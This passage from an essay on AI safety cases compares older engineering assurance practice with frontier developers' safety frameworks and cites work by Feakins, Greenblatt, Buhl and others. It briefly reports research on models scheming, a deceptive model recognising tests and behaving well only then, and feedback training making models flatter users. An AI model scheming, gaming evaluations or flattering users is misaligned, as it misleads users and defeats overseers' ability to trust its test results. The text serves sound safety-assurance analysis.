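The CBRN example shows how the developer should reason about the risk that remains after each safeguard. A model learns about CBRN weapons from its training data, which is too large for anyone to remove every relevant passage. The developer can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it will still answer some of them. The developer can then add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains even then, and training on human feedback may also have made the model more likely to flatter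 its users. Someone with the authority to accept these remaining problems must either do so or pay for more safeguards.

A reviewer could see from this history, but not from a list of test scores, that the developer had relied on refusals because it could not clean the data completely. The reviewer might then ask whether the developer could have cleaned it better.

The argument about deceptive alignment is harder to support. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. But a model that is good at deception might recognise the test and behave well for that reason, so it could pass even if it was unsafe. Clymer and colleagues thought that convincing arguments against this kind of deception would probably need fundamental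 advances in research.

The example is also only an outline, which Feakins and colleagues present as a basic illustration and plan to develop. Its evidence comes from published studies by several organisations, so it shows what sort of evidence a developer could use but not that any particular model is safe.

### Is the older tradition a good model?

Frontier AI researchers have good reasons for departing from older practice. The engineers who designed the ammunition hoist could examine every part and explain what it did. Buhl and colleagues point out that even the developers of a frontier model do not understand in detail how it works, and that it has too many uses for anyone to assess each possible accident separately. According to Goemans and colleagues, the hardest question may be whether a developer has considered enough dangers, which STPA can help answer but cannot settle.

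The critics accept part of this. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) say that general-purpose models are already appearing in clinical assistants and autonomous vehicles, and that their complexity can exceed what established assurance methods can handle. Their 2026 paper adds that mathematical proof will probably not work for such large networks. But they argue that other parts of the tradition still apply, such as keeping a hazard log and recording why somebody accepted a risk.

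There is also little evidence that the tradition works as well as its supporters believe. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that few studies have measured their effect. Habli and colleagues admit that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help. The benefits would therefore be uncertain even for a frontier developer that followed York's advice in full.

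Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are the right tool. His 2025 essay is titled *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. According to Mylius, he thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, because keeping a model secure and ruling out scheming are so hard. Feakins and colleagues report that he also worries that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that he thinks developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence.

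This is close to Leveson's warning about confirmation bias, which may apply more strongly to AI companies. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find an argument for releasing it. If no honest argument can reach high assurance, a rule that requires high assurance may encourage companies to make dishonest ones. In a risk report, a company could instead estimate the danger at, say, 2%, or state that nobody knows, and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable.

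Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a bad safety case, since a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development. A safety case and a report could contain much of the same evidence. The main difference is that a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, so a developer that cannot honestly reach this conclusion has no safety case and should not deploy. A safety case therefore constrains the developer more than a report does, provided that someone else can reject it.

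### What developers have promised

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies for assessing and controlling the risks of their models. According to Mylius, all the frontier AI companies had done so by September 2025. A framework applies to every frontier model a company makes, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the safety case should also justify the framework, for example by explaining why a model below a certain capability limit is safe to release.

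Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which describes them as safety arguments based on evidence. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to release. The review addresses part of the complaint about late safety cases, because a model can do damage inside a company before customers use it.

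The frameworks also have levels that resemble safety integrity levels, with stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, but each company defines its own. In the car industry, a brake supplier and a carmaker can both look up what ASIL D requires. Feakins and colleagues would like frontier AI to have a similar shared standard.

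Governments have done more to support research on frontier AI safety cases than to require them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both discuss safety cases, and the AI Security Institute helps develop them. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with offshore oil and gas, where British regulations have required safety cases since 1992. Under the defence standard, the Ministry decides whether to accept the remaining risk, whereas a frontier AI company that follows only its own framework makes that decision about its own product.

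The published examples are still mostly designs for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents from AI companies and researchers, none of which had been formally peer reviewed. They include sketches, a template, an example about safeguards against misuse and two company policies, but no complete safety case for a model the public can use. The list is from March 2026 and is only illustrative, so it may omit a complete case that a company has published.
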